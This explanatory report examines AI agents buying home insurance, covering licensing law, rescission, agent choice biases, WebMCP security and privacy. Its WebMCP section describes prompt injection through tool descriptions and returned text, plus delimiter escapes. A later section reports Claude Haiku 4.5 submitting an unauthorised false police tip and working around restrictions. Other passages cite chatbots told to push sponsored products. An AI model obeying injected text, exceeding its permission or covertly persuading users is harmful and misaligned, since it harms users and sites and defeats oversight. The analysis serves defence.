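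Florida authorised Kin Interinsurance Network, one of those exchanges, in June 2019. The state's licensing law covers a broader list of activities. The Florida Senate's *License and appointment required* (2024) defines solicitation as an attempt to persuade someone to buy an insurance product, including by describing benefits or premiums, making general or specific recommendations, completing applications, comparing products or advising on insurance. It is a felony to knowingly do this work without a licence or to knowingly help an unlicensed person do it. An insurer that builds tools for AI agents therefore has its own reason to care whether OpenAI needs a licence.

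### Quoting, ranking and recommending

| What ChatGPT does | Model act | Florida |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports Kin's quote because the homeowner asked for it | Probably needs no licence, because ChatGPT isn't urging anyone to apply | Describing a premium is on the list, but counts only as part of an attempt to persuade |
| Ranks five quotes | A plain list by price probably needs no licence; "apply to the first one" looks like soliciting | Comparing products is on the list, with the same condition |
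| Recommends a dwelling limit of $400,000 | General advice probably needs no licence; advice on a particular Kin policy may be negotiating if OpenAI also obtains insurance for buyers | Advising on insurance is on the list, with the same condition |

These are readings of the wording. No court or regulator appears to have applied either law to a general-purpose chatbot.

In Florida, much depends on what "persuade" means. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT only answers the homeowner's question and has no stake in the sale. A regulator could reply that telling a homeowner to "go with Kin" is persuasion, whoever profits. OpenAI's argument would be weaker if insurers paid the company for customers. Florida also forbids licensed sellers from paying an unlicensed person a referral fee that depends on whether the customer buys. If OpenAI is unlicensed, that would rule out a commission but not a flat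 fee for each referral. The coverage of Kin's launch mentions neither kind of payment.

Under the model act, much depends on what counts as obtaining insurance for a buyer. Fetching a quote probably doesn't count, because the homeowner is still uninsured. It would be harder to argue that binding a policy doesn't count. OpenAI therefore has a legal reason to let homeowners finish the purchase on Kin's own page.

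Some states have broader licensing rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *215 ILCS 5/500-15*, for example, also requires a licence, with some exceptions, to advise on policy benefits for a fee. A ChatGPT subscription might count as a fee, although OpenAI could argue that subscribers pay for a general-purpose product. The published text schedules the Illinois section for repeal on 1 January 2027.

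A company can reduce its legal risk by handling less of the insurance sale itself. Coverager's *InsurConnect comes to ChatGPT* describes an app that helps people in Texas find a licensed insurance agent and, if they consent, sends that agent their details. InsurConnect says it isn't an insurance agency and doesn't quote or sell coverage. Agencies pay it for referrals and for better placement.

### Husch Blackwell's experiment

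In Husch Blackwell's *Insurance Conversations with a Robot*, lawyers at the firm describe an "admittedly unscientific" experiment in which they asked a popular, unnamed chatbot about car insurance. They first described a driver in Austin, Texas, who had a 2021 BMW X3, worked from home and rarely drove more than ten miles away, and asked what car insurance the driver should get.

The chatbot recommended full coverage, named insurers to try and suggested a comparison tool. It said the average price in Austin was about $3,490 a year and the cheapest full coverage was about $792. The lawyers thought this was close to what Forbes or NerdWallet publishes about car insurance. The chatbot gave general advice and didn't urge the driver to apply for a particular policy from a particular insurer.

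In the second prompt, the user told the chatbot to act as "my personal insurance agent", said they would rely on its guidance, and asked which coverage to apply for and from which company. The chatbot took on the role and recommended a policy by name, with coverage amounts, deductibles and an estimated premium of $75 to $110 a month. It told the user which option to select on the insurer's website and offered to help with the quote form.

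Husch Blackwell concluded that an objective reviewer could see this as the platform trying to sell one carrier's insurance. The platform had identified itself as an insurance agent, but as far as the firm knew, its owner had no insurance licence. The lawyers thus place the legal line somewhere between giving general information and personally recommending a named policy.

That reading is convincing for soliciting, because telling someone to visit an insurer's site and choose a certain policy comes close to urging them to apply. It is less complete for negotiating, because the firm quotes Arizona's definition, which matches the model act, but doesn't work out whether the chatbot obtains insurance for anyone. The experiment covers only two prompts to one chatbot, in or after August 2025, and the user asked it to play the role. That request might not help the platform in Florida, where it is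 illegal for an unlicensed person even to claim to be an insurance agent.

ChatGPT with Kin's tools could do more than the chatbot in the experiment, because it could fill in the form and return a real price.

### The lawsuit over legal advice

In the closest court case, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had practiced law without a license. The insurer says ChatGPT helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. Nippon Life wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

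OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and doesn't practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). It also argued that Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). OpenAI could make similar arguments about ChatGPT's help with choosing insurance.

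The case was still pending on 9 October. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, points out that Nippon sued under an Illinois statute originally written for unlicensed individuals, although a different Illinois statute bars corporations from providing legal services. If OpenAI wins because the statute it was sued under is a poor fit for companies, the ruling will have little bearing on insurance, where the model act expressly covers business entities.

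States may find it easier to act against a chatbot that claims to have a licence than to decide which advice needs one. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reported that chatbots on five websites claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licences when journalists prompted them. Around the time of the Nippon suit, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue.

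### A wrong roof date, from application to claim

Suppose the homeowner who told ChatGPT "we had the roof done in 2019" lives in Florida and had repaired only a small part of a 2006 roof. ChatGPT enters 2019, and the insurer charges $1,440 a year instead of $1,800, as in the earlier pricing example. A storm then destroys the roof, which costs $30,000 to replace, and the insurer finds the 2006 building permit.

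Under the Florida Senate's *Representations in applications; warranties* (2025), a wrong statement can defeat a claim if it is fraudulent or material to the risk, or if the insurer shows that it would in good faith have refused the policy or offered different terms, including a different premium, had it known the truth. The roof's age changed the premium here, so the insurer has a good chance of meeting the test. The statute doesn't require the error to have caused the loss, so the wrong roof date could also defeat a claim for a kitchen fire.

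The insurer can then rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it never existed and returning the premiums. The homeowner would get back $1,440 and have to pay $30,000 for a new roof.

In Florida, an insurer can rescind a home insurance policy over an honest mistake in the application. In *Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's London v. Jimenez* (Fernandez, 2016), a couple had applied for home insurance with an insurance agent's help. Their application listed an alarm with central monitoring for smoke, temperature and burglary, but they had only a burglar alarm. After a kitchen fire in 2009, the insurer sought to rescind the policy. The trial court sided with the couple, but the appeals court ruled that a misstatement need not be intentional to justify rescission and that the insurer could rely on the application without checking it.

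The insurer still has to prove its case. In 2015, a Florida appeals court revived a dispute over a sinkhole claim in *Mora v. Tower Hill Prime Ins. Co.* The insurer had relied mainly on old repair documents and an executive's statement that it wouldn't have issued the policy if it had known about earlier cracks. The court wanted the insurer to explain why it would have refused. In a dispute about a roof, an insurer could point to its filed rates or a written limit on roof age.

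### Whose statement is it?

Florida's statute covers statements made "by or on behalf of an insured". *Recission due to material misrepresentation*, by the lawyers Gregory and Leininger (2024), explains that customers are responsible for an application they sign even if an insurance agent completed it, unless that agent actively did something wrong. New York law is similar. Barclay Damon's *NYS Appellate Court Dismisses Claim Based on Material Misrepresentations in Insurance Application* describes a customer who lost in court after signing a form that his broker had completed and he hadn't read.

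The result can differ if the mistake comes from the insurer's side. In Alabama, an insurer can't rely on a misstatement that is entirely the fault of its own insurance agent, according to Cozen O'Connor's *State by State Rescission Standards*. But a customer there who signs false answers written by an insurance agent usually has to accept the consequences, unless the agent deceived them.

| Who enters 2019 | Likely result in Florida | How settled |
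| --- | --- | --- |
| The homeowner | The insurer can rescind if it proves that the error was material and that it relied on it | Settled |
| An insurance agent, and the homeowner signs | The same, unless the insurance agent actively did wrong | Largely settled |
| ChatGPT, and the homeowner checks and submits the form | Probably the same | A strong analogy, but untested |
| ChatGPT, with nobody checking | The entry still looks like a statement "on behalf of" the homeowner | Untested |
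| The insurer's own software | The homeowner can argue that the insurer caused the error | Argument |

ChatGPT seems to act for the homeowner when it visits Kin's website. This is less clear with Liberty Mutual's ChatGPT app, because a customer could argue that ChatGPT is collecting answers for Liberty Mutual, which built the app.

The homeowner might also argue that the insurer already knew the roof's age. The court in *Jimenez* said an insurer has no duty to inquire further unless it has "actual or constructive knowledge" that an answer is wrong. Constructive knowledge means information the law treats the insurer as having. Kin collects roof ages from outside data, so a 2006 permit in its files could weaken its case for rescission. How far this argument would go is untested.

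The wording of the question could also help the homeowner. Miller Nash's *When the Application Is the Risk of Rescission* describes a New York insurer that lost after asking about "any uncorrected fire code violations", which five witnesses understood in five different ways. A homeowner would have a similar argument if a tool asked only for a "roof year", but not if it asked for the year of the last full replacement. An insurer can also lose the right to rescind if it renews the policy after it starts investigating the error.

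British law gives more protection to customers who make honest mistakes. Under the Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, the insurer has to pay in full if the customer answered with reasonable care. If the customer was careless and a correct answer would only have raised the premium, the insurer can reduce the payment in proportion. The homeowner in this example paid 80% of the correct premium, so under that rule the insurer would owe $24,000 of the $30,000 before any deductible.

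### Could the homeowner recover the money from the AI company?

A homeowner who loses coverage because of a human insurance agent's mistake may be able to sue the agent. *Rescission Does Not Defeat Negligence Claim* (Zalma on Insurance, 2022) describes a Michigan case in which a customer could still sue the insurance agent for creating a false application, even though the insurer had validly rescinded the policy. By analogy, the Florida homeowner would argue that OpenAI was negligent because ChatGPT recorded a vague remark as an installation date.

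That claim would be harder to win. OpenAI could argue that it doesn't owe the duties of an insurance agent and that the homeowner had a chance to correct the date. It could also rely on its terms of use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that companies use such terms to disclaim responsibility for purchases, but courts might refuse to enforce terms that put all the responsibility on the user.

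*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to the full log of what the user and the AI agent did. In one example, a user asks an AI agent to arrange contacts at Davos, and the agent commits the user to a five-figure sponsorship. The user's liability would depend on whether they controlled or knowingly approved that step. In the roof case, the log would show whether ChatGPT asked about a full replacement and whether the homeowner saw the date before submitting it. This is a sensible way to look at the facts, but courts don't have to adopt it.

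*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that companies admit only registered AI agents, each with a credential recording what its user has authorised. The credential would help settle a dispute over whether the homeowner had allowed ChatGPT to apply for insurance, but it wouldn't establish facts about the house, such as when the roof was replaced.

The homeowner might have a different claim if ChatGPT favoured an insurer because it paid OpenAI. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) calls this a loyalty problem. A person acting for the homeowner who did the same would breach a duty of loyalty, but the law has not settled whether an AI company owes that duty.

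If ChatGPT completes a purchase without anyone checking it, the homeowner is probably still bound. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, allows software to make contracts without human review. It also lets a person cancel a transaction if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error, and a company can't remove that right in its terms. Cancelling would help a homeowner who discovers that ChatGPT has bought an unwanted policy, but it would do little after a storm, because the homeowner would then have no policy to claim on.

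### The insurer's own duties

State unfair trade practices laws generally forbid insurers from misrepresenting a policy's benefits or terms. They presumably also cover the text that an insurer's tool returns, as they do advertisements. If Kin's tool returned text wrongly stating that a policy included flood damage, Kin would be responsible for the statement. If the tool returned correct information but ChatGPT misstated it, the homeowner would have a much weaker complaint against Kin.

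An insurance business is also responsible for AI it uses itself. Husch Blackwell's *Deploying AI as a Tool for Your Insurance Business* describes an agency whose AI tool recommends too little coverage and whose staff pass on the advice unchecked. The firm says that the agency can't hand its licensed duties to software and that the liability stays with the licensed seller. This would apply more clearly to a marketplace's own chatbot than to a ChatGPT session that a homeowner starts.

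The NAIC's main guidance on insurers' use of AI is a model bulletin that calls for a written programme to govern the AI they use, including systems from outside vendors. According to Bolivar, 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted it by August, and 12 states were testing a tool for evaluating insurers' AI. New York separately requires insurers to explain how AI affects underwriting and pricing. These rules would apply to the software that Kin uses to fill in applications, but they fit ChatGPT less well because the homeowner, rather than the insurer, uses it.

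The same gap may affect a vendor registry that the NAIC was planning in March. Alston & Bird describes the registry as covering companies that supply AI models and data to insurers, but OpenAI doesn't necessarily supply anything to Kin when a homeowner sends ChatGPT to Kin's website.

### What regulators said in 2026

No American insurance regulator appears to have said publicly in 2026 whether a general-purpose chatbot needs a licence to help people choose a policy. The subject would fit the NAIC's licensing task force, but the NAIC's *Producer Licensing (D) Task Force Aug. 12, 2026, Minutes* (2026) mention AI only as a means of fraud, such as impersonating licence applicants.

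Regulators and insurers have begun to discuss customers' AI agents in connection with complaints. At the NAIC's August meeting, a presentation on complaints written with AI raised the question of how to authenticate and authorise AI agents, according to NAMIC, a trade association for insurers. An answer could eventually apply to insurance applications, where insurers also need to know whether an AI agent speaks for the customer.

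In November, Schroeder (2026) reported in *California Consumer Watchdog Chief Says AI Companies That Violate State Rules Will...* that Rohit Chopra, who heads California's consumer services agency, had said it would take AI companies that break state rules to court. His warning was not specifically about insurance.

European law deals with online comparison more directly than the American model act does. The European Union's Insurance Distribution Directive treats a ranking or price comparison as insurance distribution if the customer can buy a policy through it, directly or indirectly. It exempts those who only provide information and take no further step towards a contract. It would be hard to argue that this exemption covers an AI agent that ranked five quotes and then filled in the application for the cheapest. How the directive applies to the company behind a general-purpose chatbot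 is also unsettled.

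## How reliably and safely do AI agents shop?

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for AI agents shopping for home insurance, so it is unclear how often homeowners will need those legal protections. The controlled experiments so far cover ordinary goods and services such as toothpaste, headphones and restaurant meals. Most of them test how an AI agent chooses among options it has already been given. Choosing is only part of buying insurance, but it is the part a homeowner hands over by asking ChatGPT to compare quotes.

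### A mock shop with eight products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to test what sways an AI agent's choice. Each page showed eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four, and the agent had to pick one for a typical person. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, shuffling the positions at random, changing the prices, ratings and review counts, and adding labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick".

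Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row. To compare the effects of position and price, the researchers used a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product a score that rises with a better position or rating and falls with a higher price. The AI agent's chance of picking a product is e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight products.

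For GPT-4.1, a place in the top row added 1.045 to the score, and price entered as −1.612 times its natural logarithm. The price increase that exactly cancels out the better position is therefore:

e^(1.045 ÷ 1.612) ≈ 1.91

A seller in the top row could charge about 91% more and GPT-4.1 would be just as likely to buy. The figure is about 113% for Claude Sonnet 4 but only 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

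An "Overall Pick" label also raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8% and 9%. In a simpler test, where one item was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 still failed to choose it about 9% of the time. A mistake like that would cost an insurance buyer little, since 1% of a $2,000 premium is $20. The position effect is more worrying because it could outweigh a large difference in price.

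Allouah and colleagues also replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data, much like what a website tool might return. Position still affected the models' choices, so structured data alone doesn't remove this bias. Telling the models to ignore position didn't help much either. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to it, but that instruction could be risky for a homeowner, because the cheapest policy may also have the worst storm deductible.

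### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft experiment, simulated a market in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searched for restaurants or building contractors, messaged them and received offers before choosing one and paying for it. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

The AI agents strongly preferred whichever offer arrived first. They accepted it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and almost never accepted the third. Even GPT-4.1, which did best on this measure, took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price.

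If ChatGPT behaves the same way, Kin could gain an advantage unrelated to its insurance policies, because a WebMCP tool can return a price after one call while ChatGPT may still be clicking through a rival's form. But the simulated AI agents could pay without approval. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT checks with the user before making a purchase, so a homeowner has a chance to ask for more quotes first.

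Searching more widely didn't reliably help. When the researchers increased the number of search results from three to 100, customers' total benefit (the value of what they got minus what they paid) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it could do. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. A homeowner who asks for "the best of 50 insurers" may therefore get a comparison of four or five, so it's worth asking which ones.

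The two 2025 studies found different effects of list position. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the top row in the mock shop, but in Microsoft's market it chose three identical businesses about equally often, wherever they appeared in the search results. This is possibly because the AI agent had to choose straight from the page in the shop but could contact businesses before deciding in the market.

### What has changed in newer models

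Newer work suggests that the order of a complete list now has little effect on many models' recommendations. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) tested recommendations from lists of five hotels. Averaged across models, a hotel listed fifth was only 3.7 percentage points less likely to be recommended than one listed first. The exception was an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which favoured the first hotel by about 26 points.

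Order still matters a lot when an AI agent has to search for the information itself. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on questions about fictional people and events. The first page of search results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. They swapped the order of the first two and measured how much more often the agent gave the wrong answer when the document supporting it came first. They also tested the models with the evidence supplied in full, so that no searching was needed.

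In a separate test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The table gives results for the OpenAI and Anthropic models closest to the ones people were using in late 2026.

| Model | Rise in wrong answers when the wrong document comes first in a search | The same, with all the evidence supplied | Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion from the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 points | None | 42 points |
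| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33 points | None detected | 43.5 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 points | None | None detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 points | None | None detected |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unclear, because of missing responses | None | Not reported |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most relevant model because it was one of the two that could use site tools in ChatGPT when OpenAI introduced them. When the wrong document came first, the model nearly always also opened the right one, but still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those trials. Claude Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer after opening the right document, but usually didn't open it.

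The effects of order are probably larger than a homeowner would see, because the AI agents in that test had only three searches or document openings per question. That was too few to read all the evidence, so relying on the first document was sometimes the best they could do. The test with a wrong suggestion allowed eight. In both tests, the agents had to find a fact, not choose a product. The study didn't cover the newer models OpenAI has since released.

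Still, the results suggest that homeowners should have ChatGPT collect all the quotes, with their deductibles and exclusions, before it compares them. They also suggest not opening with "I've heard Kin is the cheapest". After a wrong suggestion, GPT-5.6 Sol was 41 percentage points less likely to find any evidence against it.

### How much can a seller's wording change?

A seller can also influence an AI agent by changing a product's description. When Allouah and colleagues had a second AI system rewrite one product's description without inventing features, the product's share of purchases rose significantly in a quarter of the cases. The largest gain was 23.6 percentage points, for a phone cover.

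Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this influence in money. They showed a model two closely matched products at the same price and added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one. Then they raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The increase is what the sentence is worth to the seller.

Across 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines, six kinds of wording each led the models to choose the product described that way at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. But the price increase needed to cancel out the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, which would be $32 to $428 a year on a $2,000 insurance policy. The models preferred a product described as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over one described as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", and this change was among those that took the largest price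 increases to cancel out, even though both descriptions give the same information.

The reference model was GPT-4o, which is old by late 2026, and the models could answer only "Left" or "Right". An AI agent that can compare two policies in detail may do better. The method would still work well for insurance. A researcher could add "trusted by 250,000 homeowners" to one of two identical quotes and measure how much extra premium ChatGPT would accept. State laws against misleading advertising wouldn't prevent this, because the sentence could be true.

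AI agents can influence their own users as well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book using a chatbot or an ordinary search page, and some chatbots had instructions to promote sponsored books. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two such experiments with 2,012 participants. Participants chose sponsored books much more often when the chatbot actively persuaded them than when the books were placed in search results. When participants were offered $1 in place of their book, the persuaded group wasn't significantly less likely to keep it.

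That last result is mildly reassuring for books, which a reader can judge in an evening. It is less reassuring for insurance, because a homeowner may not discover that a policy was a bad choice until the house is damaged.

### Tests of real insurance quotes

No independent test of Kin's ChatGPT quotes appears to exist. The closest published trials concern other companies, and none of them checks prices carefully.

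In August a reviewer bought car insurance after using Insurify's app in ChatGPT, according to Market Realist's *Can You Actually Buy Car Insurance Through AI?* (2026). The app asked about the vehicle, driving history, address, previous insurance and desired coverage, then showed real-time quotes with payment schedules and liability limits. The reviewer went to the chosen insurer to bind the policy. The app didn't ask for a phone number, and the reviewer got no spam afterwards.

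The account of Insurify is useful evidence that a shopper can get from a ChatGPT conversation to an actual policy, but it doesn't show that the price was right. It gives no premiums and doesn't say whether the same answers produced the same price on the insurer's own website. The reviewer was also very favourable to Insurify, praising the company's customer ratings as well as the app. Market Realist found that ChatGPT without the app explained coverage well but couldn't provide real quotes.

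Coverager's attempt with Nsure returned no quotes, and Husch Blackwell's conversation with a chatbot produced only an estimate, so neither substitutes for a proper test of Kin. Such a test would need to check prices, include other insurers, and change the order in which ChatGPT visits them. If ChatGPT's recommendation changed with the order while the quotes stayed the same, the comparison would be unreliable even if every price were correct.

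### Instructions hidden in a tool

The people developing WebMCP have been open about its security problems. Huang (2025) presented the main ones to the standards group that November in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*. Huang works at Microsoft, one of the two companies behind the proposal.

The most serious problem is prompt injection, in which an AI agent treats text on a website as an instruction. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation site for web developers, describes two ways this can happen with WebMCP. A malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name or description, which the agent reads before calling any tool. An honest site's tool can also return text from someone else that contains instructions. For example, a marketplace might pass on an insurer's description of its own policy that includes an instruction to rank that insurer first.

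Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the website's text as one sequence. Developers can train a model to resist suspicious instructions, but Chrome for Developers warns that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model.

In the Microsoft experiment, some models resisted manipulation much better than others. Bansal and colleagues placed hidden instructions and other manipulations in the descriptions of simulated businesses. With GPT-4o, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely resistant to every tactic. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but had some trouble with the more aggressive injections. These results are from 2025 and don't cover newer attacks or models.

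WebMCP has a label, untrustedContentHint, that a site can attach to a tool when its results may include other people's text. The developer of the AI agent can then separate that text from real instructions, either by surrounding it with special characters or by encoding it. Special characters add little text, but an attacker who guesses the closing characters can make the rest of the text look trusted. Encoding is harder to escape but increases the text the model has to process by about a third. The label is also voluntary, and a malicious site has no reason to use it.

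Another safeguard is a second AI model that checks each planned action against the user's request without seeing the suspicious text. That could stop an AI agent from sending a birth date to an unrelated site. It would help less against a biased recommendation, because the agent can say "Insurer A is the best choice" without taking any unusual action.

Chrome for Developers also recommends limiting an AI agent to websites relevant to the task. This works well for somebody who wants a quote only from Kin. But to compare quotes, the agent has to visit many insurers' sites, and any of them could contain content meant to influence what the agent says about the others.

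### Tools that mislead or ask for too much

A tool may also do something other than what its description says. Huang gave the example of a shopping tool called "finalizeCart", which could mean reviewing the cart or completing the purchase. Similarly, an insurance tool called "save quote" might also record the shopper's consent to sales calls. The description could be careless or deliberately misleading, and the AI agent may not be able to tell which.

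On a W3C security mailing list, Jones (2025) highlighted the WebMCP group's own warning that a tool's declared intent is not guaranteed to match what it does. Jones wanted a separate system to compare what a tool did with what it was supposed to do. This would be useful for an online shop, where an order confirmation shows what happened, but it might detect an unwanted purchase only after it was made.

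Chrome for Developers advises AI agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or read-only hint clearly indicates otherwise. This still relies on the site being honest, and the WebMCP group's *security privacy questionnaire* acknowledges that the hint may lead an agent to skip confirmation. It also says the draft has no binding guidance yet against misusing tools for sensitive actions such as purchases.

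In December 2025, members of W3C's WebML community group discussed how to avoid asking the user for permission twice, once from the site and once from the AI agent (*WebML CG Teleconference*, 2025). They also worried that a malicious site could mislead people if its own text appeared in an official-looking browser window. Johann Hofmann of Google suggested that the standard could require consent, but said web standards shouldn't dictate exactly what the window looks like.

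Some tools may work exactly as described but request more personal data than they need. In Huang's example, a clothing site needs a dress size and a price range, but its tool also requests the shopper's age, location and pregnancy status. A person filling in a form would notice the extra questions, but an AI agent might answer them from earlier conversations without the shopper realising.

Google advises having a second model check that the tool needs each piece of personal information. This check is harder for home insurance than for a dress purchase, because an insurer has good reasons to ask for a birth date, past claims and whether anyone runs a business from the property. A dishonest site could hide an unnecessary question among the many legitimate ones. OpenAI requires ChatGPT to explain what sensitive information it is about to send, which gives homeowners who read the explanation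 a chance to object.

Comparison shopping adds the risk that an AI agent will carry information from one site to another. A homeowner might give ChatGPT their current policy to help it find a better one, and ChatGPT might then reveal the existing premium to a new insurer. The *security privacy questionnaire* says this can happen with any AI agent that visits several sites, with or without WebMCP. The draft's section on the problem was unfinished when the group wrote the questionnaire.

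### Where the homeowner's data goes

Getting a home insurance quote through ChatGPT can leave the same personal details with two companies under different privacy rules. If a homeowner tells ChatGPT their address, birth date and past claims, OpenAI receives them. If the homeowner approves the quote request, Kin also receives the details its tool collects, and deleting the chat doesn't delete Kin's copy.

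| Who has the data | What it receives | What it may keep | Main American rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, as the AI company | The conversation, including details Kin didn't need, and the quote | The conversation, subject to OpenAI's policy and the user's settings | Federal law against deceptive practices; general state privacy laws |
| The browser | The page, the tool call and its result | Ordinary browsing data, such as cookies and history | Depends on the browser's maker, which is also OpenAI in the desktop app |
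| Kin | The tool's inputs, plus property, claims and credit data from other sources | The quote and the facts behind it | Federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws; state insurance laws |

OpenAI's consumer policy in 2025 was to keep ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them, then remove them within about 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason to keep them. OpenAI could also train its models on conversations unless the user turned that off. A homeowner should check the current settings before typing in a claims history.

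WebMCP adds little to what the browser stores. According to the *security privacy questionnaire*, a tool's registration lasts only as long as the page, and the standard doesn't create data that persists between browsing sessions. But the end of a registration doesn't erase the conversation or anything the tool has sent to the insurer.

State insurance regulators enforce the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, against insurers. It generally requires an insurer to notify applicants and let them opt out before it shares their private information with unrelated companies. There are many exceptions, including for companies that help process the application. Applicants have some protection even if they never buy a policy.

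It is less clear how that law treats OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission's data security rule under the act covers "finders", companies that bring buyers and sellers together. ChatGPT is arguably a finder when it locates an insurer for a homeowner, but OpenAI could reply that it provides a general-purpose assistant. That argument appears untested. Either way, the Commission can take action if OpenAI breaks the promises in its privacy policy.

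About 20 states have general privacy laws, including California, Texas, Virginia, Colorado and Tennessee, where Kin sells insurance. These laws typically let people see and delete the data that a company like OpenAI holds about them. Florida's law is much narrower, mainly covering companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that also earn most of it from online advertising, sell smart speakers or run a very large app store. State privacy laws usually exempt insurers, or data covered by federal financial privacy law, so a homeowner may be able to make OpenAI, but not Kin, delete a birth date.

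Arizona, California, Georgia and Virginia also have insurance laws, based on an NAIC model, that let people see personal information in an insurer's files and ask for corrections. These rights could help if an AI agent gave the insurer a wrong claims history.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an insurer checks someone's credit or claims history with an outside reporting company to decide whether to offer a policy and at what price. If the insurer charges more because of the report, it has to tell the customer, which matters because the report may be wrong. The Supreme Court ruled in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that this requirement can apply to a first policy as well as a renewal.

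An AI agent could easily leave that notice out of its summary and report only the price. The homeowner would then not learn that an old claim or somebody else's debt had raised the premium. The courts also don't seem to have decided whether an insurer meets its duty by giving the notice to an AI agent. Showing the notice on the page and repeating it in an email would be safer.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

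In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip without authorisation to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the wider problem on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

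The police website marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The case is relevant to shopping because an insurance quote also starts with a form on a public website. An AI agent that can submit a tip could also fill in a quote form with a stranger's address or an invented claims history. WebMCP's form tools would normally wait for a person to click Submit, but that is weak protection if the AI agent can also click buttons. Insurers therefore need their own checks, including a way to recognise applications that no customer requested.

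We can't infer from this incident how often ChatGPT would send an insurance form without permission. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from another company, and it wasn't shopping for a customer or using a tool from Kin. A homeowner is also more likely to notice an unauthorised purchase than the staff of a police website are to notice an unauthorised submission, since the insurer would send the homeowner a bill. But the most obvious sign of an unauthorised quote request might be an email from an insurer the homeowner had never contacted.

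## What does it change for buyers, insurers and insurance agents?

Many Americans already use AI to learn about insurance, but far fewer are ready to let it act for them. *AI Begins to Wield Significant Influence* (2026), by the market research firm JD Power, found that 29% of car and home insurance customers had used AI to research coverage, service an account, prepare for a claim or look for a new policy. The firm collected 8,352 evaluations in June and July. The 29% includes people who only asked an insurer's own chatbot about a bill, so the share who would send ChatGPT to Kin for a quote must be smaller.

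### From interest to a purchase

People seem more willing to let AI get a price than to let it decide. Recamara (2026), in *Consumers want AI speed and a human agent*, reported on two insurance surveys. The Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America, a trade body known as the Big "I", paid for one, and the software company Insurity ran the other. Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, cited a Vogue Business survey about fashion and beauty. PYMNTS has published a broader figure on AI assistants and shopping.

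| Survey | Who answered | What they would accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Big "I" | American consumers | 6% would rely on AI alone after an accident, a storm or a major loss |
| Insurity, February | More than 1,000 American adults | 46% were comfortable with AI producing a quote, 22% with AI filing a claim and 16% with AI deciding on a renewal or cancellation |
| Vogue Business | Fashion and beauty shoppers | 31% would hand their shopping to an AI agent, and 24% trusted a chatbot's recommendations |
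| PYMNTS | "Interested consumers" | 49% would let an AI assistant handle both routine and large purchases |

Insurity's 46% figure is the closest match to Kin's service, which gets a quote and leaves the purchase to the homeowner. The PYMNTS figure looks more encouraging than it is because it excludes everyone who wasn't interested.

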